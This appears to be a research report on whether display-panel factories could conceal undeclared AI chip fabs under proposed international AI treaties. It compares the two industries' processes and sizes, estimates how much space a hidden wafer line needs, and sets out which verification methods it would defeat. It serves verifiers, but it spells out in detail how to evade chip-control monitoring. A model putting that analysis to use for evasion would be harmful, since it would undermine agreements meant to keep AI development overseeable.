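# Flat-panel display plants as possible cover for advanced chip fabs

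## Why a display plant might hide a chip fab

A flat-panel display plant makes screens for televisions, computers and phones. It builds transistors in thin films on sheets of glass, at least one for every coloured dot on the screen. A chip fab (short for fabrication plant) builds far smaller transistors on silicon wafers to make processors or memory. Both kinds of factory use cleanrooms, where filters keep dust out of the air. Both lay down thin films, print patterns on them with light and etch away the unwanted parts. Both are also very large, with their own gas yards, water treatment and heavy power lines.

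Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would restrain AI by controlling the chips it runs on. The parties to such an agreement would need some assurance that no state makes AI chips in an undeclared fab, a chip factory that the state was required to report but did not. A display plant is an obvious possible cover for such a fab, because making displays would explain much of what an observer would see.

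### What an undeclared fab would do to an agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full text of such a treaty, led by the United States and China. It bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations. It also requires states to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip from 2022) into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit is low. The scheme relies on keeping a record of chips, so new chips have to be recorded as they leave the fab. Article VI therefore puts chip plants under monitoring, starting with fabrication, and halts AI chip production wherever monitoring is not feasible.

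*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three tasks: preventing the misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips from being diverted, and finding chips that are already hidden. If control of new chips works, enforcers need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement takes effect. An undeclared fab would add to the hidden stock with every batch of wafers, so enforcers would have to keep searching indefinitely.

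Suspicion alone could also do harm. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, argues that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can tell if the others comply. A country with a large display industry would have to convince its rivals that its display plants make only displays, even if it had never considered making anything else in them.

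### Published verdicts on covert fabs

Most researchers who have considered covert fabs think they are impractical. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and that international rules with a whistleblower programme may be enough to catch an attempt. They assume a state willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion. They state this judgement in one line of a long list of methods, and their reasons are scattered through the rest of the report.

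Fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, so there are few to watch. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and Scher and Thiergart think that tracking such components could probably prevent covert production for years. They estimate that only hundreds to thousands of experts can contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and they doubt that a state could build state-of-the-art production without such experts. People who know about a covert fab may also reveal it to inspectors, a whistleblower office or a foreign intelligence service.

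The argument from machines is weaker for the least advanced chips in the advanced range. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most AI processors, produced its first 7 nm chips in 2018 on older deep-ultraviolet machines, so a fab can count as advanced without EUV. Scher and colleagues call the supply chain "hard to clandestinely replicate", but add that China has an emerging domestic chain that already produces some notable AI chips. A state with its own toolmakers depends less on suppliers that a treaty body can monitor.

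Some of the proposed signals would also work poorly around a display plant. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an international body might track cleanroom components, but display makers buy these openly and in bulk. They concede that satellites may struggle to tell data centres from other industrial buildings, and a wafer line inside a display plant would probably be no easier to pick out.

In the newest and firmest assessment, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today because such a fab would be too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this to hold for the coming years. Their conclusion would weaken if dangerous AI came to need less computing power, since a smaller and simpler fab would then be enough, though they argue that hidden data centres would be the worse problem by that point. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) also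 thinks a new way of making chips without huge fabs is unlikely to appear soon, because new processes have historically taken decades to mature. That history may be a poor guide if AI speeds up the research, and Scher and Thiergart warn that superintelligent systems might find new production methods.

Size and complexity are separate obstacles to building a secret chip fab. A state that already owns a vast cleanroom building, built openly for an innocent purpose, has solved at least part of the size problem, but that doesn't give it the ability to make a 7 nm transistor. Much of the case for or against display plants as cover therefore depends on how much of the difficulty of building a secret fab lies in the building itself.

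### How verifiers propose to look

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) draws on nuclear practice to propose different measures for finding undeclared machines inside a declared fab and for finding a wholly undeclared fab. In a declared fab, inspectors can check the building against its design information, monitor what the fab buys and watch what crosses the perimeter. For undeclared fabs, Baker proposes national technical means (satellites and other monitoring that a state can do without the other's consent), monitoring of fab suppliers' sales, and challenge inspections to settle suspicions about particular places. A wafer line in a display plant doesn't fit neatly into either case. The building would be publicly known, but because it is not a declared fab, inspectors would not have its plans or monitor what enters and leaves.

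Challenge inspections require a prior suspicion, and Baker looked at where such suspicions have come from. The International Atomic Energy Agency has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four states, and its routine procedures were not the main source of suspicion in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had extraordinary powers after the Gulf War. Almost all of these cases involve states where the agency's stronger inspection rules were not in force, so the record may understate what good rules can achieve. Still, it suggests that a plant with a believable cover story could go unvisited for a long time unless someone informs on it.

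Other proposals include much the same tools. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists surveillance for new fab construction, control of equipment and materials, on-site inspection, and shutdowns that outsiders can confirm from satellite images and electricity use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates fab-construction monitoring and equipment restrictions as deployable now. That rating sounds right for a new fab on a bare site, but it is less reassuring for a fab hidden in a display plant that has stood for fifteen years.

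Proposals also differ in what they cover. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight and found that six track chip production but only three provide for inspections of fabs. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires oversight when a monitored chip plant closes or changes its use. Whether it would cover a plant converted to making chips would depend largely on how it defines sites "potentially producing AI chips", which it also monitors. The draft leaves that definition to an annex that nobody has written yet.

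Inspectors could detect a hidden fab more easily once inside the plant. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, point out that the presence of an EUV machine indicates what kind of chips a site can make, and that floor area or the number of lithography machines limits how many it can make. In a display plant, floor area would be misleading because panel production may take up most of it, and inspectors would have to distinguish the lithography machines used for chips from those used for panels. This should not be hard for someone who knows both industries.

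### From glass sheet to screen

Most flat panels are either liquid-crystal displays (LCDs) or organic light-emitting diode (OLED) displays. An LCD has a light behind its pixels. A voltage at each pixel changes how the liquid crystal turns the light's polarisation, which controls how much light passes through a polarising filter at the front. An OLED pixel makes its own light in thin organic layers that glow when a current passes through them. Holding a current steady takes more circuitry than holding a voltage. Nikon, which makes lithography machines for display plants, says a 4K LCD has more than 24 million transistors, one for each of three colours in over 8 million pixels, and an OLED display has several times more.

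Display makers choose among three main materials for these thin-film transistors. Amorphous silicon, whose atoms have no regular order, is cheap but carries charge slowly. Oxide semiconductors, usually a compound of indium, gallium and zinc, carry charge at least ten times as readily. Polysilicon, made by briefly melting an amorphous film with a laser so that it solidifies into many small crystals, carries charge more readily still. None of the three performs as well as the single crystal of a silicon wafer.

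Production begins with the transistor array. Machines wash a bare sheet of glass, up to about three metres on a side, and coat it with a thin metal film and then with photoresist, a light-sensitive lacquer. A lithography machine shines light through a mask that carries the circuit pattern, repeating the exposure several times because the sheet is so large. Developer washes away part of the resist, an etching step removes the metal that is no longer protected, and a final wash strips off the remaining resist. The line repeats this cycle for the insulator and semiconductor, the metal contacts, and the transparent electrode of each pixel. An amorphous-silicon array needs only about five masks, while a polysilicon array needs perhaps twice as many.

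For an LCD, a parallel line prints red, green and blue filters on a second sheet of glass. In cell assembly, machines put drops of liquid crystal on one sheet, press the two sheets together in a vacuum, seal the edges and cut the joined sheets into panels. After the array stage, an OLED line instead evaporates organic materials onto the glass in a vacuum, often through a fine metal stencil that puts each colour in its place, and then seals the panel against air and moisture, which would soon ruin it. In the module stage, both kinds of panel get driver chips and cabling, and LCDs also get a backlight. Display factories therefore routinely receive silicon chips, but as finished parts from another company's fab.

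### From wafer to AI chip

A logic fab starts with a polished slice of a single silicon crystal, 300 mm across. Its front end, the part of the process that builds transistors and wiring, also runs in cycles of deposition, resist, exposure and etching. Between these steps, the fab fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts, heats the wafer to repair the damage, polishes each layer flat and measures the result. It builds the transistors first, then adds ten or more layers of metal wiring, each aligned to the one below.

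Advanced chipmaking stands out for its number of production cycles. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD figure of more than 1,000 process steps, with as many as 500 specialised chemicals for some chips. An advanced wafer spends roughly three months in the fab. A small error in any of several hundred of those steps can spoil the chips, so a new fab with the right machines may still take years to produce many working chips.

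After the front end, testers probe each chip on the wafer, a saw cuts the chips apart, and advanced packaging joins the good ones to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. This last stage matters to a verifier because a hidden wafer line would produce only bare processor chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the memory and that TSMC dominates the packaging. A state with an undeclared fab would still have to obtain both, and someone might notice it doing so.

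Almost all of the overlap between the two industries is in the transistor array, where both deposit, print, etch and clean, and use some of the same gases, such as silane. Colour filters, liquid crystal and cell assembly have no counterpart in a logic fab. Even the shared steps differ in temperature and scale. Display glass starts to deform at temperatures much above 600 °C, so display makers have to build transistors at lower temperatures than chipmakers, who heat wafers to more than 1,000 °C. The finest lines on a panel are a micrometre or more wide, compared with tens of nanometres on an advanced chip.

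### What a cover site has to supply

A cover site is a plant whose declared business explains the buildings, deliveries and staff that a hidden activity needs. The cover for a wafer line has to explain many such things.

A cover story has to account for the fab's shell, meaning the building with its structure, cleanroom and site services but without the production tools. A display plant looks most convincing here, and chipmakers have taken over closed ones. Among the production tools, a display company can explain deposition and etching equipment, but it cannot easily explain a machine that prints patterns on 300 mm wafers unless it has a declared sideline that uses wafers, as a few do.

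A display plant employs hundreds of process engineers, so their presence would not raise suspicion. An influx of known specialists in advanced logic would be harder to explain, and the building would not hide it from anyone who tracks those specialists. Each additional person who knows the secret could also reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work among its main layers of verification and treats satellite images as a less robust supplement. It also cautions that the value of a whistleblower programme depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. The paper is about the use of AI chips, but the same reasoning applies to making them.

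Finally, a cover needs a believable account of what enters and leaves the plant. A working display plant takes in glass and ships panels, and its customers know roughly how many. If the plant draws power and gas for months but ships very little, its operator needs a separate explanation for that.

How well a display plant meets these demands depends on its condition, so the assessment has to take three cases separately:

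- *The refitted plant.* A display factory has closed, and its owner installs a wafer line but goes on describing the site as a display plant. All of the space is free. The trouble is the traffic, because a plant that supposedly makes panels ought to ship some.
- *The partitioned plant.* A display factory keeps working, and a wafer line runs in a walled-off part of it. Panels, glass deliveries and power bills are all genuine. But the wafer line has to live with the building's existing floors and services, and with a large workforce next door who are not in on the secret.
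- *The new build.* A state puts up a factory that it announces as a display plant and designs from the start for wafers. The building can be as good as any fab's. The deception then has to begin before the first concrete, in front of contractors, equipment suppliers and anyone who monitors the construction of large cleanrooms.

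## Glass sizes, floor area and the room a wafer line needs

In all three cases the wafer line has to fit inside a building that was sized, or was claimed to be sized, for glass. Display makers sort their lines by glass generation, a label for the size of sheet that a line handles. The labels vary slightly between sources, so the sheet's dimensions matter more here. *BOE Formally Announces B16 G8.7 IT OLED Fab* (DSCC) lists a new OLED line in Chengdu, China, as Gen 8.7, while *BOE to light up its B16 8.6-Gen flexible IT OLED line* (Mertens, 2025) lists the same line as Gen 8.6. Both give the sheet size as 2.29 by 2.62 metres.

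| Generation | Sheet (m) | Area (m²) | Equivalent in 300 mm wafers | Typical products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen 6 | 1.50 × 1.85 | 2.8 | 39 | Phone screens |
| Gen 8.5 | 2.20 × 2.50 | 5.5 | 78 | Six 55-inch TV panels |
| Gen 8.6 or 8.7 (OLED) | 2.29 × 2.62 | 6.0 | 85 | Laptop and tablet screens |
| Gen 10 | 2.88 × 3.13 | 9.0 | 128 | Large TV panels |
| Gen 10.5 | 2.94 × 3.37 | 9.9 | 140 | Eight 65-inch TV panels |
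| 300 mm wafer | 0.30 across | 0.071 | 1 | About 60 large AI dies |

A die is one chip's worth of silicon, before packaging. A Gen 10.5 sheet has the area of about 140 wafers, as the table shows.

### Why larger glass needs a larger building

A wafer weighs a little over 100 grams, and fabs move wafers in sealed boxes of 25, usually on rails under the ceiling. A Gen 10.5 glass sheet has more than twice the area of a king-size bed, is only about half a millimetre thick and weighs around 12 kg. It sags unless it is supported across most of its width. A robot that turns the sheet on the spot needs a clear circle about 4.5 metres across, and every aisle and lift on the sheet's route has to allow for its size.

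Larger glass needs larger tools. A deposition chamber has to enclose the whole sheet in a vacuum, and many machines group several chambers around a central robot. Applied Materials, which makes deposition equipment for both industries, supplied the first Gen 10.5 line with systems for glass about 80% larger than the Gen 8.5 standard (Applied Materials 2016). The line is in Hefei and belongs to BOE, the largest Chinese panel maker. BOE (2017) gave its design capacity as 120,000 sheets a month, or about 4,000 a day. At that rate, if one step stops for an hour, the plant needs space to store more than 160 waiting sheets.

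Display makers accept all this because larger glass is more profitable. Hendy estimates in *Gen-10 Fabs Will Create Upheaval in the Display Market* that profit rises with the area of the sheet while the cost of the plant rises only with the square root of that area, though defects and handling costs reduce the gain beyond a certain size.

Hendy also notes that glassmakers have to produce Gen 10 glass next to the display plant. *BOE's Wuhan LCD factory paired with Corning's Gen 10.5 glass factory* (Lee, 2021) describes one example, a glass factory that Corning, an American company, built beside BOE's plant in Wuhan. The largest display plants may therefore have a foreign supplier next door that knows how much glass they take, which should be useful to a verifier.

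Logic fabs are large even though wafers are small, because each wafer goes through more than 1,000 process steps and the machines for those steps fill the building. BOE's Gen 6 plant in Beijing can start 50,000 sheets a month, or about 139,000 m² of glass. The first three phases of Fab 18, a site in Tainan that TSMC planned for 5 nm chips, can start a little over a million wafers a year, or about 5,900 m² of silicon a month. TSMC therefore planned more than 1.5 times as much floor area as BOE to process less than a twentieth as much material by area.

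### Land, floor and cleanroom

Reports of plant sizes often mix up several quantities. Site area is the land inside the fence. The footprint is the ground that the buildings cover, which satellites can measure well. Total floor area includes every storey, along with basements and offices. The cleanroom, where the production tools stand, is usually a small fraction of the total floor area.

Some published figures are wrong. TechNode's *Display panel maker BOE launches $8.72 billion production line construction* (2024) puts the site of BOE's new Chengdu plant at about 1,400 acres (570 hectares), while China Daily (2026) puts it at 92.5 hectares. Someone probably misread mu as acres. A mu is a Chinese unit equal to a fifteenth of a hectare, so 1,400 mu is about 93 hectares.

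Published floor areas for Fab 18 also conflict, though less obviously. TSMC (2018) announced a total floor area of 950,000 m² and a cleanroom of more than 160,000 m², about 17% of the total. Global Taiwan Institute (2026) gives a roughly similar cleanroom share, 20–25% of floor space, and says the largest space is the sub-fab, the level below the cleanroom that houses supporting equipment. But the institute's total interior area is 410,669 m², less than half of TSMC's figure. Even 25% of that is only about 103,000 m², much smaller than the cleanroom TSMC announced. The institute's total probably covers only part of the site.

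Even a correctly measured footprint can be a misleading guide to a building's floor area. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, is expanding a wafer fab at Lingang in Shanghai. Lingang Special Area Administration's *规划设计方案调整公示（第四次）*, a planning notice from April 2026, shows that SMIC raised the new phase's total floor area by 27%, from about 469,000 to 596,000 m², while cutting its footprint by 4%. All of the added space is underground, so the enlarged design would look slightly smaller from above than the old one.

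| Plant | Makes | Site (ha) | Total floor (m²) | Cleanroom (m²) | Starts per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSOT T6, Shenzhen | Gen 10.5 panels | – | 900,000 | – | – |
| BOE, Beijing | Gen 6 panels | 42 | 607,000 | – | 50,000 sheets |
| BOE, Chengdu | Gen 8.6 OLED panels | 92.5 | – | – | 32,000 sheets |
| TSMC Fab 18, first three phases | 5 nm chips | 42 | 950,000 | over 160,000 | over 83,000 wafers |
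| SMIC Lingang, all phases | Chips on 300 mm wafers | 60 | 1,272,000 | – | – |
| Powerchip, Tongluo | 55–28 nm chips | 11 | – | 28,000 | 50,000 wafers |
| Texas Instruments RFAB | Chips on 300 mm wafers | – | – | 26,000 | – |

The figure for the T6 plant of the Chinese panel maker CSOT comes from CEEDI (2021), an engineering group whose subsidiary designed the plant. CEEDI called the main building the largest panel factory in the world. For the Beijing plant, CEEDI reproduces the official approval, which gives 607,000 m² for the whole complex. That total includes a research building and four ten-storey dormitories for shift workers, so the factory itself is smaller.

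Large logic fabs are therefore similar in size to large display plants. The plot first announced for Fab 18 is the same size as that of BOE's Beijing plant. A fab as large as Fab 18 could not fit into a small part of T6. However, an undeclared fab at a small fraction of that scale could still seriously damage an agreement.

### Sizing a line of 5,000 wafers a month

Suppose that a hidden line starts 5,000 wafers a month, with 60 large AI dies on each, and that half of the dies work:

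5,000 × 60 × 0.5 × 12 = 1.8 million good dies a year

Each 7 nm die would be weaker than an H100. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, performs about a third as many operations per second as the H100 on typical AI work. If the hidden dies matched the A100, and the state could also get the memory and packaging, the line would add the equivalent of roughly 600,000 H100s a year, compared with the limit of 16 in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues.

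A wafer line needs floor space for its tools, while the silicon itself takes up almost no room. A month's 5,000 wafers have the same total area as 36 sheets of Gen 10.5 glass, and BOE's Hefei plant, at its design capacity, starts processing that many sheets in about 13 minutes.

Full-size 300 mm fabs are a good guide to how much cleanroom a wafer line needs. R&D World's *Cleanroom Design and Environmental Control Technologies* (2015) gives RFAB, a Texas Instruments fab near Dallas, 284,000 square feet of open cleanroom, or about 26,000 m². Focus Taiwan reports 28,000 m² for the fab that the Taiwanese chipmaker Powerchip opened in Tongluo. Both are ordinary sizes, because each phase of TSMC's Fab 18 has 58,000 m² of cleanroom, about double that of a standard logic fab, according to Evertiq's *TSMC kickstarts 3nm volume production*.

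Tongluo also has a stated capacity of 50,000 wafers a month, so it has about 0.56 m² of cleanroom for each monthly wafer. At that rate, 5,000 wafers a month would need 2,800 m². Fab 18 is the better guide, because Tongluo makes chips at 28 nm and coarser, which take far fewer steps than advanced chips. Fab 18 has 160,000 m² for 83,000 wafers a month, or 1.9 m² each, more than three times Tongluo's figure. At Fab 18's rate, 5,000 wafers a month would need about 9,600 m².

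TSMC's later 3 nm production gives a rough check. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* cites reports of around 60,000 wafers a month from two or three phases of Fab 18. At 58,000 m² per phase, that is 1.9 to 2.9 m² per monthly wafer, or 9,700 to 14,500 m² for the hidden line. A 7 nm process is simpler than either, and might need less space. But a state without EUV machines has to print the finest layers in several passes, with extra deposition and etching between them, which offsets some of the saving.

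A small line also uses floor space less efficiently than a large one. It needs at least one of every kind of tool, and a second of any whose breakdown would stop production, even if many of them sit idle for part of the day. Adding 50% for this, which is a guess, gives 14,400 m². A fair estimate for the line is therefore 10,000 to 15,000 m² of cleanroom.

The line's 15,000 m² cleanroom would fill less than 2% of T6's total floor area of 900,000 m², but it also needs a sub-fab, air handling, chemical rooms and much else around it. If the hidden line has the same ratio of cleanroom to total floor area as Fab 18, the whole operation takes up 57,000 to 86,000 m², or 6 to 10% of T6.

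| Assumption | Cleanroom (m²) | With support space (m²) | Share of CSOT T6 | Share of BOE Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 wafers at Tongluo's rate (too low for advanced logic) | 2,800 | 17,000 | 2% | 3% |
| 5,000 wafers at Fab 18's rate | 9,600 | 57,000 | 6% | 9% |
| The same, plus half for small scale | 14,400 | 86,000 | 10% | 14% |
| 12,500 wafers at Fab 18's rate | 24,000 | 143,000 | 16% | 23% |

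The last row allows for poor yield. A new line with inexperienced staff might get one good die in five instead of one in two, and would have to start 12,500 wafers a month to produce the same 1.8 million good dies. That line would still fit within a quarter of the smaller plant. The estimate for support space is probably too high, since a display plant already has offices, water treatment and gas stores that a wafer line could share, if they are good enough.

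The estimate also has a lower limit. A line that started 500 wafers a month would still produce 180,000 good dies a year at the original yield, but it would need nearly the full range of tools, so its cleanroom would be much more than a tenth the size of the original estimate.

### Empty space in display plants

A working plant has room for a wafer line only if part of it is empty or the owner is willing to clear space. Empty space is common enough in this industry to attract little notice. Metal News (2021) reports that BOE built its Wuhan plant with spare space for another 25,000 sheets a month, about a fifth of the Hefei line's design capacity. If space scales with output, the spare space in Wuhan was probably larger than the hidden line would need. BOE said in 2021 that it would fill the space with more panel equipment.

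New plants also take years to fill. Mertens expected BOE's Chengdu line to begin mass production at the end of 2026 but realistically to reach full capacity only by 2029. Hendy found that display makers had built only about half of the capacity they announced, partly because they make big announcements to deter rivals. It would therefore be quite normal for an inspector to find a large unused hall in a display plant.

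One BOE project comes close to the example in size. In April 2025, a BOE company sought builders to convert about 10,500 m² of an existing display factory in Beijing into a line for microdisplays, which are tiny screens on silicon (*京东方硅基微显示项目 施工招标资格预审公告*, Beijing Public Resources Trading Service Platform, 2025). The new cleanroom was to take over part of the second floor of the cell-assembly area, with supporting equipment directly below it. The converted area includes changing rooms, laboratories and gas and chemical rooms, so it is smaller than the hidden line as a whole. The building work was to take 159 days and cost an estimated 96 million yuan (about $13 million). BOE had earlier planned another small line, for LED displays, in 2,700 m² on the third floor of the same building, according to a filing from CEEDI.

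BOE advertised the microdisplay work openly, and making microdisplays is far less demanding than making 7 nm logic. Still, a display company can evidently free up 10,000 m² in an old factory in less than six months without putting up a new building.

There are also many such factories. According to TrendForce's *LG Display's Guangzhou LCD Plant Officially Transferred to CSOT* (2025), CSOT alone owns nine LCD lines from Gen 6 to Gen 10.5, with 22.9% of the world's large-glass LCD capacity. If other companies' lines are of similar size, the world has about 40 such LCD lines, plus OLED lines. Verifiers would have at least twice as many possible cover sites to consider as there are fabs that make cutting-edge AI chips.

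### What a verifier can learn from floor area

The cap on output that Wasil and colleagues would infer from floor area is too high to be useful for T6. A building of 900,000 m², if it were all fab and as productive as Fab 18, could start about 79,000 wafers a month and produce 28 million good dies a year on the assumptions above. The hidden line would make a sixteenth of that. An area limit tight enough to exclude such a line would also flag every large display plant in the world, including those with no hidden line.

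Floor area is more useful to an inspector inside the building than to an analyst with satellite images. A cleanroom the size of two football pitches is too big to pass off as a storeroom, and anyone with accurate floor plans and the right to walk the whole site should notice if it is left out of the tour. Satellite images don't allow this check if the building's outer walls haven't moved.

Floor space is a real constraint only for a partitioned plant, which has to use its reserve space or give up panel production. If it gives up production, customers and glass suppliers can see its output fall.

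Size is a weak reason to rule out a covert fab in a state with a big display industry, because a strategically important line would fit into a tenth of a building that the state already owns or could openly build. Koopmanschap and Barten rule out a covert fab partly because of its size. Without that argument, their conclusion depends on complexity and on whether a floor laid out for glass is clean, steady and well supplied enough for wafers.

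## Cleanrooms, vibration and services: would the building do?

A display plant already has filtered air, strong floors and its own supplies of power, water and gas. A wafer line needs all of these to a higher standard, and the gap is much larger for some than for others. The room air is nearly good enough, but the floor under the lithography machines usually isn't, and a new foundation can only partly make up for that.

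### Particles in the air

Engineers grade cleanrooms by counting airborne particles. On the ISO scale, a cubic metre of class N air may hold up to 10^N particles that measure 0.1 micrometres (µm) or more, so class 5 is ten times cleaner than class 6. For particles of some other diameter D, in micrometres, the limit per cubic metre is:

10^N × (0.1 ÷ D)^2.08

Class 6 air may therefore hold a million particles of 0.1 µm or more, but only about 35,200 of 0.5 µm or more.

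| ISO class | Particles of 0.1 µm or more, per m³ | Particles of 0.5 µm or more, per m³ | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | Right around the wafer in an advanced fab |
| 4 | 10,000 | 352 | Display plant, where glass meets the air |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 35,200 | General display production; chip fab rooms with operators |
| 7 | – | 352,000 | Washing bare glass, packing panels |
| 8 | – | 3,520,000 | Least critical display areas |

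ASHRAE's *Clean Spaces*, a 2019 handbook chapter from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, lists cleanroom classes from ISO 5 to ISO 8 for display plants, depending on how exposed the product is. *Oversized cleanrooms assume huge role in emerging flat-panel display production*, by O'Halloran, Grout and Pettengill, is more detailed but dates from when Gen 5 glass was new. It puts general production at ISO 6, areas where glass is exposed to the air at ISO 4, and washing and packing at ISO 7. These are design values, and a running plant may be cleaner or less clean.

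The transistor array hall is the part of a display plant most like a chip fab. O'Halloran and his co-authors describe cell assembly as closer to light industry. In an OLED line the organic layers go on in a vacuum, so room air matters mainly while the glass moves between machines.

Chip fabs can manage with ISO 6 rooms because their wafers hardly ever touch the room's air. Chipmakers used to clean the whole room to the standard the wafer needed. *Clean-room Technologies for the Mini-environment Age*, a 2007 review of Hitachi's cleanroom products by Kure, Hanaoka and colleagues, explains that with 300 mm wafers chipmakers began to clean only the space around the wafer. The sealed box that carries the wafers docks against a minienvironment, a small enclosure on the front of the tool with its own fan and filter. The door of the box opens into the enclosure, and a robot carries each wafer from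 there into the tool.

The industry roadmap that Kure and colleagues cite called for ISO 6 in the room and ISO 2 at the wafer in 2007, with the wafer requirement tightening to ISO 1 by 2010. It also forecast that the room requirement would relax to ISO 7 during the 2010s and ISO 8 after 2019. This change has been slower than forecast. ASHRAE still gives ISO 6 for rooms where operators work and mentions ISO 7 only as a possibility. It adds that most newer chip cleanrooms are ISO 5 or cleaner, which suggests that some owners want a margin.

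A display hall at ISO 6 meets the usual standard for a chip fab's cleanroom. The air at the wafer has to be 100,000 times cleaner, but the equipment that achieves this comes with the wafer tools and the boxes that hold the wafers, so it doesn't depend on the building.

An ISO 7 area would need more airflow to reach ISO 6. For tall cleanrooms, ASHRAE lists typical downward air speeds of 0.04 to 0.08 metres per second at ISO 7 and 0.13 to 0.18 at ISO 6, which is about two and a half times as fast at mid-range. Display plants blow air through thousands of fan-and-filter units in the ceiling, and ASHRAE says it is easy to add more. Display companies do upgrade such rooms. BOE, for example, planned to put its microdisplay line in a former cell-assembly area.

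### Chemicals, temperature and humidity

Particle filters don't stop gases, and an advanced chip can fail because of stray molecules that a display transistor would probably survive. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2024 Edition Yield Enhancement* (2024) gives model estimates of how long clean silicon can sit in air before too much oxygen bonds to its surface. The estimate is 5 to 50 seconds with ozone at 1,000 parts per trillion, a common control limit in fabs. Bare silicon in ordinary humid cleanroom air lasts one or two seconds.

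These limits apply to the newest logic and to a few sensitive steps, such as cleaning just before the transistor's gate goes on. A 7 nm process should tolerate slightly looser limits. IEEE recommends flushing the wafer boxes with clean gas and controlling chemicals wherever tools handle wafers in air. As with particles, the tools and boxes provide most of the protection.

The building still determines how much contamination those defences must handle, and a working display plant nearby can add to it. Ammonia is a particular problem because it spoils the photoresists used in deep-ultraviolet lithography. The roadmap in Kure and colleagues' review cut its ammonia limit from 5,000 to 2,500 parts per trillion between 2007 and 2010. O'Halloran and colleagues estimate that a Gen 5 display plant emits about 85,000 m³ of ammonia exhaust an hour, more than a typical chip fab. ASHRAE warns that a fab's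 exhaust fumes can re-enter the building through its air intakes.

A wafer line beside a running panel line would therefore need chemical filters on its air intakes as well as at its most sensitive tools. According to ASHRAE, chip fabs increasingly filter all their air chemically anyway. Hitachi's engineers found that recirculating 80% of the air inside a minienvironment through the same kind of filter cut contamination by more than 90%. In a closed display plant, the nearby source of ammonia is gone, so filtering the air is much the same as in any fab.

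Wafers also need steadier and drier air than display panels. *Various Energy-Saving Approaches to a TFT-LCD Panel Fab* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) reports that most LCD plants hold temperature within one degree of 23 °C and relative humidity within five points of 55%. ASHRAE gives a tolerance of about 0.3 °C for the machines that print patterns on wafers, and 35 to 50% humidity, held to within two or three points, for critical areas in general. Enclosures can control temperature locally, and Hitachi built one that kept the air at its outlet within 0.001 °C over ten minutes.

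Drying the air takes a little more electricity. In a simulation of a plant in Hsinchu, Taiwan, Chang and colleagues found that lowering the moisture from 9.6 to 9.1 grams per kilogram of air raised the plant's yearly electricity use by 0.94%. Air at 22 °C and 45% humidity holds about 7.4 grams. If electricity use rises in proportion, drying the entire plant to that level would take about 4% more electricity, and drying only a wafer line's share would take much less.

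### How still the floor has to be

A lithography machine has to keep its mask, lens and wafer aligned while it prints. If the floor shakes, the printed lines blur or land in the wrong place. Floor designers use standard limits called the vibration criterion (VC) curves, which Colin Gordon and his associates developed. Each curve caps the floor's root-mean-square velocity, a kind of average over time, in every narrow band of frequencies. The stricter curves cover 1 to 80 Hz.

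Daeil Systems' *Generic Vibration Criteria*, a technical note from a maker of vibration isolators, pairs each curve with the size of detail that it suits:

| Level | Velocity limit (µm/s) | Detail size (µm) | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 400 | – | People can feel it |
| VC-B | 25 | 3 | Older lithography |
| VC-C | 12.5 | 1–3 | LCD steppers and scanners |
| VC-D | 6.25 | 0.1–0.3 | Many electron microscopes |
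| VC-E | 3.12 | Below 0.1 | The most sensitive systems |

Chipmakers generally aim for VC-D to VC-E where they print advanced chips, so a display floor at VC-C moves two to four times too fast. At 10 Hz, a floor at the VC-C limit moves by about 200 nm and a floor at the VC-E limit by about 50 nm. That 200 nm is small compared with a line on a display panel, which is at least a micrometre wide, but it is several times the width of a fine line on an advanced chip. A scanner's mounts remove most of the motion, but its manufacturer still limits how much the floor may vibrate.

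A factor of four is a lot to ask of an existing floor. Brownjohn, in *Vibration control of sensitive manufacturing facilities*, explains that vibration, more than weight, determines the structure of a chip fab. Inside the building, people walking are a major cause of vertical vibration. To resist it, chip fabs have massive floors with ribs typically more than a metre deep. A widely used rule of thumb estimates the velocity that walkers cause as:

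v = C ÷ (k × f)

Here k is the floor's stiffness, f is its natural frequency and C is a constant taken from measurements in fabs. Going from VC-C to VC-E requires four times the k × f. If the floor's mass stays the same, its natural frequency rises with the square root of its stiffness, so the floor has to become about two and a half times as stiff. Deeper beams help only up to a point, because the cross-beams and columns that support them also bend.

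Some display-plant floors may vibrate less than their VC-C rating suggests. Brownjohn applied three methods to one floor design and predicted vibration of about 8, 12.4 and 17.4 µm/s from a single walker. Only the last figure exceeds the VC-C limit. Finished floors also tend to respond less to footsteps than the models predict.

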